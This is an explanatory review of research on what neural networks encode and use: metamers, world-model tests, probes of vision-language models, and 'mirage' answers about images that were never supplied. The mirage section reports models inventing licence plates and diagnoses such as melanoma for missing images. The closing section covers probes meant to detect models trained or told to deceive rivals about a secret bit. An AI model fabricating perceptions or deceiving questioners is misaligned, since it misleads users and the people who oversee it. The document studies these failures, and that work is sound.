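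A classifier should merge two photographs of the same dog from different angles by giving them the same activation. But if it also merges them with an image that looks like static, that activation can't reliably indicate whether the picture contains a dog. Feather and colleagues also found that when people couldn't recognise a model's metamers, other models usually couldn't either. This suggests that many of the merges are specific to one network, since other models do the same task without them.

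This evidence has two limits. The metamers look like static, which cameras rarely capture, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model confuses ordinary photographs. The match is also only approximate, and a decoder with unlimited power might separate the photograph from its metamer by tiny differences in their activations. The model's own later stages don't separate them, though, and that is usually what matters to someone who relies on the model.

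### Testing whether a model recognises the same corner

Metamers reveal where a model wrongly treats different inputs as the same, but a model can also wrongly separate inputs that it should treat as the same. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for both errors without looking at activations. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, then checked whether the models treated two routes to the same corner alike.

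The usual test is whether a model's next move is legal, but this can badly overstate how much of the game's state the model represents. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a player who ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so telling them apart requires testing a sequence of moves long enough to be legal on only one of them.

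To test merging, the researchers pick two routes that lead to the same state, meaning the same current corner and destination. They list the continuations that the model accepts after each route, where accepting a turn means giving it a probability above 1%. The two lists should match because the state is the same. A pair of routes scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

The test for separation takes two different states and finds the shortest continuations that separate them, meaning those that are legal from the first state but not from the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts from only the first state. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that are in fact legal from only the first state.

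| Routes in training | Next turn legal | Probe finds current corner | Merging score | Separation precision | Separation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models score very well on the legal-turn test and the probe. But the two trained on shortest paths fail both at merging routes that lead to the same state and at separating different states. The model trained on random walks almost always separates different states, but it merges two routes to the same state only half the time. In this respect, it resembles the full list of moves in the grid example.

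These failures matter when the model is forced off its chosen route. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one to simulate a detour. The shortest-paths model completed 99% of its trips without an illegal move when there were no detours, but 8% when detours replaced 10% of turns. The random-walks model completed all of its trips at that detour rate, and 74% when detours replaced 75% of turns. Separating states seems to have been more useful here than merging them.

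The researchers also gave eight large language models seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but had a merging score of 0.21, which means it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible after two equivalent sets of clues. (The paper says that no model scored above 0.40, but its results list a score of 0.53 for Qwen 1.5.) These models are now several generations old, so we can't infer from their scores how current models would do.

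### What a model builds on when it learns something new

A model may be able to do more with its representations than its existing predictions require, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how models learn new tasks. They invent a task whose answers depend only on the true state, such as predicting a random yes/no label assigned to each board position in the game Othello. They train the model briefly on a few examples, look at its answers for new inputs, and repeat this with many invented tasks. If the model builds on the true state, it should give the same answer for two inputs with the same state, and often give different answers for inputs with different states.

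One of their models learned to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact. Newton's law gives the force on a planet from its mass, the sun's mass and the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three didn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

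The Othello results suggest that the models were relying on which next moves were legal rather than on the full board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.62 for separating different boards, while one that started the new tasks with random weights scored 0.84. Learning the game had therefore made the transformer more likely to treat different boards as the same. Across all the architectures tested, the models were especially likely to do this when the boards allowed the same next moves. Another model, which had to reconstruct the whole board, often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right.

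This is a sensible way to merge boards if the only task is to choose a legal move, but it will fail on any task that depends on the rest of the board, such as working out which player has more pieces. However, the test shows only what the models build on when they learn something new. Their activations might still contain the full board, or a planet's mass and velocity, in a form that the extra training didn't use.

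### Why a kept difference may have no effect

If two inputs produce exactly the same activation, that activation can't be accurate for both about any property on which they differ, and a component that receives nothing else can't respond to the difference. Even when the activations differ, one can misrepresent its input, and the next component may not use the difference.

A linear probe recovered the current corner from the random-walks taxi model's activations 99% of the time, so the model encoded the taxi's location. Yet in half of the merging tests, which compared two routes to the same corner with the same destination, the model accepted different continuations depending on the route. The probe didn't check the destination, which is also part of the state, but since both routes shared it, the model's choice of turns must have depended on something besides location and destination.

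Passing the merging test wouldn't prove that a model uses a particular activation either. The test compares the whole model's outputs, and a transformer can look back at the earlier moves at every step. The model might work out the corner again from those moves each time and never use the activation that the probe reads. To find out whether the model uses that activation, a researcher would have to intervene on it.

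## Visual evidence that is encoded but not used, and answers with no image behind them

Suppose someone shows a vision-language model a red traffic light, asks what colour it is, and gets the answer "green". The model's activations may not encode that the light is red, or they may encode it and the language model answers "green" anyway. A better image encoder could fix the first problem but wouldn't help with the second.

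In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimate how often each problem causes a model's errors. They call an error a *visual-representation failure* if the activations lack the evidence for the right answer, and a *visual-utilization failure* if the activations contain that evidence but the model doesn't use it successfully. The second category is broader than failing the use criterion, because it includes errors where the evidence affected the output but didn't lead to the right answer. For example, if the evidence raises the probability of the right answer, "red", from 10% to 40% but the model still answers "green", the error is a utilization failure.

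The researchers can't directly observe whether the activations contain enough evidence, so they treat this as a latent variable and estimate it with a probe called VELens (Visual Evidence Lens). They then calculate how far the probe's mistakes could shift the estimate.

### How VELens works

The researchers designed VELens for questions about one property of one object, such as "What is the color of the car?" They used photographs in which people had already outlined the objects and listed their properties, so they knew both the right answer and where to look for the evidence. To check whether the activations support the right colour, VELens goes through these steps:

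1. Collect the activations that represent the picture inside the language model. Each one corresponds to a patch of the picture, and VELens keeps only the patches that show the car.
2. Turn each activation into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, using the matrix that the language model normally applies to its last layer to choose the next word. Applying this matrix to earlier layers is a technique called the logit lens.
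3. Find the right colour's place in the ranking, and calculate the share of rival colours that rank below it.
4. Average these shares over the patches, which gives one score per layer.
5. Feed the scores from all the layers into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that the researchers have trained on other photographs to predict whether an object really has a given colour.

Suppose the car is yellow, and the ranking for one patch puts "red" 25th, "yellow" 40th, "blue" 300th and "green" 900th. "Yellow" ranks above two of its three rivals, so the patch scores 0.67. The other 38 words ranked above "yellow" don't affect the score because they aren't among its rivals.

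VELens uses two classifiers to check whether the model has located the car. One compares the word "car" with every other word in the vocabulary, and the other learns to distinguish the patches that show the car from the rest of the picture. VELens counts the evidence as present only if both detect it.

In these models, the picture comes before the question, so the question can't influence the activations that VELens reads. The language model's general knowledge can, however. For example, a patch with the outline of a banana might move "yellow" up the ranking even if the encoder has lost the banana's colour.

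Veikherman and colleagues tested VELens on LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both openly available and small by current standards. For LLaVA, the AUROC was 0.97 for colour and material and 0.91 for shape. For Qwen, it was 0.94 for colour and material and 0.87 for shape. An ordinary linear probe did nearly as well on Qwen, at 0.92 for colour, 0.94 for material and 0.86 for shape. But the probe needs a separate classifier for every colour, whereas one version of VELens also works for colours not in its training data.

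VELens was less good at detecting whether the model had located the object. The researchers got better results using the model's attention, the weight it gives each earlier token when computing a new activation. They checked whether the word "car" in the question put more weight on the patches that show the car. Combining this test with VELens's test for the property gave their best overall AUROC, 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

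### Putting bounds on the estimate

For each error, let M = 1 if the probe detects the evidence and M = 0 if it doesn't. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. The simplest estimate of μ is the share of errors with M = 1, but the probe can produce false negatives and false positives.

To allow for this, the researchers run the probe on two altered versions of each picture. One makes the evidence weaker and gives the verdict M₋, and the other makes it stand out and gives the verdict M₊. Neither change should alter the right answer. Then, counting only the pictures on which the model originally made an error,

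1 − P(M = 0) / P(M₋ = 0) ≤ μ ≤ P(M = 1) / P(M₊ = 1)

The lower bound comes from splitting the negative verdicts into two groups:

P(M = 0) = μ · P(M = 0 | evidence present) + (1 − μ) · P(M = 0 | evidence absent)

The first term can't be negative, so P(M = 0) is at least (1 − μ) · P(M = 0 | evidence absent). This conditional probability is unknown, so the researchers substitute P(M₋ = 0), the probe's rate of negative verdicts after they weaken the evidence. Rearranging gives the lower bound on μ. The upper bound follows in the same way from the positive verdicts.

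In an invented example, a model makes 100 errors, and a probe detects the visual evidence in 70 of them. When researchers blur the object in each picture, the probe is negative on 90. When they highlight the object instead, it is positive on 95. The share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence is then at least 1 − 0.30/0.90, or 66.7%, and at most 0.70/0.95, or 73.7%.

The bounds depend on an assumption that Veikherman and colleagues call probe dominance. It has two parts:

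- When the evidence is truly absent, the probe gives a negative verdict at least as often as it does on the weakened pictures.
- When the evidence is truly present, the probe gives a positive verdict at least as often as it does on the highlighted pictures.

They argue that the probe is supposed to detect exactly this evidence, while changing the picture affects it only indirectly and perhaps incompletely.

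The first part could fail in the banana example. Blurring a banana hides its outline as well as its colour, so the probe can no longer infer "yellow" from the shape and gives a negative verdict. But if the encoder has lost only the colour, the probe may still infer "yellow" from the outline and wrongly give a positive verdict. It would then give fewer negative verdicts when the evidence is truly absent than on the blurred pictures.

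This could make a large difference. In the invented example, suppose the probe gives a negative verdict in only half of the cases where the evidence is absent. If 60 errors lack the evidence, the probe wrongly gives a positive verdict for 30 of them. If it also detects the evidence in all of the remaining 40 errors, the total matches the observed 70 positive verdicts. The true share would then be 40%, far below the supposed minimum of 66.7%.

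### How many errors had the evidence

The researchers applied the method to 6,074 photographs and asked about colour, material and shape. They weakened the evidence by adding random noise to the object at 30% strength. They made the object stand out by blurring everything around it.

| Model | Errors with evidence present | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% |

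We can work backwards from these numbers to see how much they depend on the assumption. The probe was negative on 15.6% of LLaVA's errors, so a lower bound of 77.5% implies that it was negative on about 69% of the noisy pictures. If the probe detects absent evidence less often than that, the true share of utilization failures could be lower than 77.5%. The lower bound would drop below half only if the probe detected absent evidence less than 31% of the time for LLaVA, or less than 60% of the time for Qwen. The claim that most errors are utilization failures is therefore fairly secure for LLaVA and less so for Qwen.

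The upper bound adds little. When the researchers tested these changes on LLaVA, blurring the surroundings raised the share of errors with detectable evidence only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which puts the upper bound at about 97%.

Some of the "errors" may also come from the labels. The researchers merged the data set's detailed descriptions into a short list of 11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes. "Beige" became "white", "off white" became "gray" and "octagonal" became "triangular". A model could therefore represent a stop sign's shape accurately, answer "round" and be marked wrong. If the probe had learned from the same labels to associate octagons with "triangular", this would count as a case where the model had the evidence but failed to use it. Such cases would inflate the estimate, though probably not by enough to account for most of it.

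If the diagnosis is right, increasing the model's attention to the object should correct a larger share of the errors in which the evidence is present than of those in which it is not. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by multiplying the attention from the text to the object's patches by about seven at every layer, before the model rescales its attention weights. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detectable evidence and 12% of those without. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

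The difference is in the predicted direction. Some of the 12% may be cases where the probe missed the evidence, and others may be luck, since any change to a wrong answer will sometimes produce the right one. But about three quarters of the errors with detectable evidence remained, so either the model needs more than extra attention to use this evidence, or the probe sometimes detected evidence that wasn't there. The pictures with detectable evidence may also be clearer, which would make their errors easier to correct by almost any method.

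### Blurring the part of the picture in question

A more direct way to test whether a model uses part of a picture is to blur that part and see whether the answer changes. This is the approach of *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*. Software finds the object that a question mentions and blurs it. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) then measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token have moved:

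VSI = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability with the clean picture, q is its probability with the blurred one, and the sum runs over the most likely tokens. The index is zero if these probabilities don't change. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 85% and "no" takes up the difference, the index is about 0.01, using natural logarithms. The study counts a model as insensitive on a question if the index is below 0.05.

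By this measure, six vision-language models were insensitive on 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. They still used the pictures to some extent. When the whole picture was blurred instead of one object, the share of questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive fell from about 42% to 6%.

A model might be insensitive to blur because its encoder doesn't register it. To check, the study trained a linear probe on the last layer of each model's encoder to distinguish blurred pictures from clean ones. On 83 pictures, the probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the same pictures.

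Those 83 pictures were selected from a pool of 200 because blurring the object had barely moved Qwen3-VL's output, so it was expected that Qwen3-VL's top answer would rarely change, and it changed on only 2% of them. The other five models changed their answers on 6% to 11%. The selection affects these figures too, though less directly, because models tend to be insensitive on the same questions (the average rank correlation between two models was 0.40). On a comparison set where Qwen3-VL was sensitive, the probes did better, at 86% to 91%, and the models changed their answers more often. The results therefore show that on some pictures the encoder registers a change and the answer stays the same, but they can't be used to estimate how common this is.

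The study summarises the disconnect by subtracting the answer-change rate from the probe's accuracy, which gives a gap of at least 0.65 for every model. This gap exaggerates the disconnect because a probe that learned nothing would still be right half the time. A model whose answer never changed would therefore have a gap of 0.5 even if its encoder registered nothing.

The probe also has a different task from the model. It only has to detect blur, while the model has to answer a question whose right answer may be the same for both pictures. If a spoon is blurred, the right answer to "Is there a spoon in the image?" is still "yes." On POPE, a benchmark of questions like this one, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive, and on none of the fifth where it was most sensitive. Insensitivity was therefore a warning sign on POPE, but most of the least sensitive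 answers were still correct. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, the error rate was lower on the least sensitive fifth (15%) than on the most sensitive (25%).

VELens avoids this problem because it looks for evidence of the right answer. The advantage of the blurring test is that it measures how blurring affects the model's output, instead of inferring from a wrong answer that the model didn't use the evidence.

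### Where the evidence is lost

The two studies also probe different parts of the model. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* probes the encoder's last layer, and VELens probes the language model's layers. Their results can therefore differ and still both be correct for the layers they probe. For example, if the encoder represents the colour of a car but the connector loses it on the way to the language model, a probe on the encoder would suggest that the evidence is encoded but not used, while VELens would classify it as not encoded.

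This kind of loss seems to happen, since the chart-reading probes mentioned earlier did better on the encoders than on the language models' layers. A language model could also make up for a weak encoder, for example by combining several unclear patches into a clear representation of a car. VELens would then detect good evidence in the language model, even though a probe on the encoder might find little.

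VELens looks for a car's colour only in the patches that show the car. But inside the language model, each patch's activation can include information from earlier patches, so information about the car can end up in the activation for a patch of road or sky. VELens could then miss it and wrongly report a representation failure. The language model might also base its answer mainly on activations outside the car, in which case the evidence that VELens finds could be correct and readable but irrelevant to the answer. To find out which activations affect the answer, researchers would have to change those inside and outside the object separately and compare the effects.

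Some of the evidence may also appear too late for the model to use. Veikherman and colleagues scored each layer separately and found that evidence generally became easier to read in later layers. In Qwen, evidence about colour and objects rose sharply near the end, where little computation remains to move information from the picture to the answer. The logit lens can't show whether the evidence really appears that late, because it detects only information in a form that resembles the model's output vocabulary, and the colour might be present much earlier in another form.

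The balance between the two kinds of failure may differ when the information arrives as text. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models short Python programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, and asked how many of each shape the picture would contain. They shuffled the lines of code, so the edges of one shape could be far apart in the program. The same models did much better when given the finished picture.

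Singh and colleagues compared two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, with the text-only models they were built from. The vision-language models did no better on the code, with or without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Linear probes recovered the number of rectangles and trapeziums about equally well from both kinds of model. Learning to process pictures apparently had not improved the models' representations of shapes described in words.

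The researchers then trained a vision-language model to predict, from the code alone, the activations it would have had for the picture. The model got better at counting shapes in code, even though this training included no questions or answers about counting. Improving the representation therefore helped in this case. This doesn't contradict Veikherman and colleagues, whose models received actual photographs, but it suggests that failure to use encoded information may not be the main limitation for every kind of input.

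VELens covers a narrow range of questions, even about photographs. The answer to "Is the cat to the left of the dog?" depends on how the two animals are positioned, and finding evidence of a cat and a dog doesn't show that the model represents which is on the left. Answering "What company manufactures this car?" also takes knowledge that isn't in the image, so an error could come from missing visual evidence, missing knowledge or a failure to combine the two.

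### Descriptions of pictures that were never supplied

All these studies examine what happens to the evidence in a picture given to the model. A model can also produce an answer that seems to rely on visual evidence when there is no picture.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call this the mirage effect. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions that assume a picture, with ten in each of 20 categories, and sent the questions to models without a picture. Examples include "What is the license plate number shown?" and "Identify the type of tissue in this histology slide." GPT-5 judged the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty.

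The researchers tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, among others. On average, the models gave mirage responses to more than 60% of the questions. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

Some responses were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the license plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and reported exactly 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. For the histology slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

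The exact rates should be treated with some caution. The judge looked only for an admission that the image was missing or a sign of uncertainty, so a vague response with no visual details would also count as a mirage. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The researchers also tested the models through programming interfaces, and found that the companies' consumer apps pointed out the missing picture more often. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the apps' mirage rates to a similar level.

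Their medical test used the same false statement about an attachment. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a nonexistent skin photograph, electrocardiogram, brain scan, chest X-ray and pathology slide, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph fails to upload but the software is told it is there, the patient could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis with no image behind it.

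### Why a correct answer isn't evidence of perception

A mirage can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, with and without the visual material. Their mirage score is the accuracy without the visual material divided by the accuracy with it. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% for individual benchmarks and tended to be highest for the medical ones.

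These scores overstate how much the models get from the text, because some answers will be right by chance. If a model is right on 70% of yes/no questions with the pictures, it could flip a coin without them and still have a mirage score of 71%. For GPT-5.1, we can make a rough correction from the published counts, by subtracting the score for random guessing from both accuracies before dividing:

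| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |

The last column corrects for random guessing, assuming five answer options for the first two benchmarks and four for MMMU-Pro. Without images, the model still keeps about half of its advantage over guessing.

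The question's wording, the answer options and general knowledge can all hint at the answer. Benchmarks can also have patterns that people don't notice, and some of their questions may have been in the model's training data. To find out how much such patterns can help, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the larger vision-language models they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The small model had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own training questions, but its score shows that a model can come top on this benchmark without seeing the X-rays.

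The model's explanation doesn't show whether it used the image either. The small model also produced plausible descriptions of what the X-rays supposedly showed. A vision-language model can write "the image shows a fracture in the left wrist" because it detected a fracture or because the question suggested one.

### The no-image control

The no-image control tests how much of a model's accuracy could have come from something other than the picture. Researchers run the benchmark with the pictures, then again without them, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged. Without a picture, the answer R depends only on the question Q, the model's weights and chance, so it carries no information about the scene W beyond what the question provides. In the earlier notation, I(W; R | Q) = 0. Any accuracy above chance must come from the text and what the model learned in training.

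A control that removes the image should not tell the model that it is missing, because this can underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images, using either the unchanged prompt or one that said the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tested. They suggest that when the model answers as if an image were there, it draws on patterns that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing, but they haven't identified the mechanism.

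Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the pictures and 60 without them. If its answers don't vary from run to run, the pictures must have turned at least 20 wrong answers into right ones. The model may also have used the pictures on the 60 questions it answers correctly without them. The control therefore identifies answers that we can't count as evidence of perception, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the pictures when it gave those answers.

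Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean method removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the picture, then compares the models on the remaining questions. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions in each of the three benchmarks in the table. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The models' rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks.

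That 15.4% is a poor estimate of how well GPT-5.1 can interpret microscope images, because B-Clean keeps only the questions that the models get wrong from the text alone. A model that repeated its text-based answers would score zero on these questions, whereas random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5.1's low score suggests that the text often leads it to the same wrong answer even when it has the image. But the deleted questions may include many on which it did use the image. The researchers recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

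A no-image control also fails when a model correctly points out that the picture is missing and declines to answer. Its accuracy without pictures is then zero, which makes it look as if all its answers depend on vision, but the model might still rely on the text whenever it is given a picture. To test for this, researchers can ask the same question about two pictures with different right answers. A model that ignores the picture will give the same answer both times, so it can be right at most once.

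These controls would also be useful alongside VELens. Veikherman and colleagues examine only errors, so their estimate of how many are utilization failures leaves out cases where the evidence was present but the model answered correctly without using it, such as when the model that answers "yellow" about every banana is shown a yellow one.

### Looking for mirages in the activations

When a model is given a picture, its output alone may not show whether it relied on the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to determine this from the model's activations.

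Nobody has true labels for whether a model relied on a picture, so the researchers ran each question with and without its picture and compared the two responses. They labelled the response given with the picture "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer or was unsure without the picture. They left out cases that fitted neither description.

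Mirage-like and non-mirage-like responses might differ just because they are about different topics. To reduce this problem, the researchers had another model rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like response and another didn't. They trained their probes on these pairs, which had the same picture and nearly the same question. As a check, they also trained a simple text classifier on only the words of the responses.

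These are the results for two models, for linear probes on the activations that each layer passes to the next. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Benchmark | Probe on activations | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 72.0% | 59.1% |
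| Qwen3-32B-VL | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes did better than the text classifier in every test, but sometimes by only a few points, and each test used at most 100 responses. The activations do seem to contain some information about whether a response is mirage-like, especially for radiology questions, but not enough for a reliable detector.

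Another type of probe, which used the difference between a model's activations with and without the picture, did much better, at 71% to 97%. But the labels also come from comparing those two runs, so the probe may be detecting a difference between the responses. If the model without the picture writes that it can't see anything, its activations will differ from those of a run in which it describes an X-ray. The probe also requires running the model without the picture, and anyone who has done that can compare the responses directly.

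The probe predicts how the model would have responded without the picture, so even a perfect score on these labels wouldn't tell us whether the model had used it. Suppose a model uses an X-ray to correctly detect pneumonia, but would also have answered "pneumonia" without it. The label would still be "mirage-like".

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the vision encoder or the connector. For the matched pairs, we should expect this if those parts process only the picture. Both members of a pair have the same picture, so their activations there would be identical, and no probe could tell them apart.

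The researchers also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, the text contains enough information to answer the question, and the model ignores the picture. In the second, the text isn't enough, and the model forms a false picture in its activations and answers from that. If they are right, removing clues from a benchmark's text would help only with the first kind.

Their evidence for this comes mainly from differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where another model judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like responses couldn't be answered without the picture, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question's text changed the probability that Ovis assigned to the right answer, compared with the prompt "What is the answer?" On average, the text raised this probability for MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA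 but lowered it for VQA-RAD.

A simpler explanation for mirages on VQA-RAD is that many of its questions have yes/no answers, so a model that habitually answers "no" can give the same answer with and without the picture. This requires neither a false picture nor useful clues in the text. When the researchers trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the picture and questions that didn't, accuracy stayed at about 60%, although separating two different mechanisms should have made each one easier to detect. Singh and colleagues found no sign that learning to process pictures gives a model better visual representations of text. This is weak evidence against the idea that a question alone produces anything like a picture inside the model, because they tested different models on code instead of medical questions. Ben-Levi and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis. Testing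 it would require changing the activations that supposedly contain the false picture and checking whether the answer changes too.

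## What a probe's score identifies

Ben-Levi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model had used a picture, but they trained their probes to predict how the model would have responded without it. Every probe has a version of this problem, because training only fits it to a set of labels, and more than one property can match the same labels, as in the plural-subject example.

### How a linear probe works

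A linear probe turns a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If h is (2, −1), w is (1, 0.5) and b is 0, the total is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe ranks inputs by how far their activations lie along it. When the labels are "true" and "false", *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) calls this direction a truth direction.

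A high score on new inputs shows that a weighted sum of the activation's values can recover the label, at least for inputs like those in the test. The score alone doesn't establish whether "truth" is the right name for what the probe recovers.

### Control tasks

An early worry was that a probe might learn the task by itself. Suppose an activation identifies the current word but contains nothing about grammar. A large enough probe could still label parts of speech well by memorising that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article.

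Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these random tags. A probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which tag. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

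| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the random ones. Its advantage on the real tags may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

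Each word always has the same random tag, so an activation that identifies the word also determines the tag. This is a problem for treating the tags as something only the probe could know. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered it with a probe that prompts the language model. That probe ranked worst of those tested on selectivity, but another test in the same paper ranked it least able to learn the task by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a message can convey the labels to someone who has the activations, which penalises a probe for memorising a long list.

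Researchers still use control tasks, often in a modified form. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels between whole sequences, so that memorising words can't help. On a task with two equally common answers, the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time and the control probes about 50%. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) randomised the model's weights instead of the labels. Its truth probes had an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomised network, so they evidently needed something that the model had learned.

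A control can also test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's score. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from earlier steps, so a probe could score well just by detecting the step's position. The study therefore used controls in which the labels were shuffled among activations from the same step. Step position can't explain why the real probes' AUROCs were higher than the controls', by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

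This method works only if the data contain successes and failures at the same step. If every early step had succeeded and every late one had failed, shuffling within a step would have changed nothing.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

Some researchers have proposed using truth probes as lie detectors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe's training labels can cause it to score below chance on a model that has learned to deceive. Such a score therefore doesn't establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

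The experiments use a game in which the prompt tells a language model the value of a secret bit, for example that an access flag is 1. Someone who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit. Some models learned the game through rewards, and others were told to deceive rivals.

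A probe could learn to predict the true bit or the answer that the game prescribes. With an ally, these are always the same:

| Questioner | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, and another trains a prescribed-answer probe on the same trials. Both use the same activations and the same labels, so they get the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Testing the probe on more ally trials can't reveal which of the two properties it tracks, because the labels for both are the same on those trials too.

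### Why the two scores add up to one

On rival trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites. Here are four such trials with invented probe scores:

| Rival trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

To get the AUROC for truth, we compare each trial whose true bit is 1 (A and B) with each trial whose true bit is 0 (C and D) and count the pairs in which the probe scores A or B higher. This happens only for B against D, which is one pair in four, so the AUROC is 0.25.

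To get the AUROC for the prescribed answer, we compare the same four pairs, but now C or D should score higher in each. The probe ranks every pair correctly except B and D, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

The same thing happens with any number of trials. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one and vice versa, and a tie counts as half either way. Therefore, for any probe trained on ally trials,

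AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

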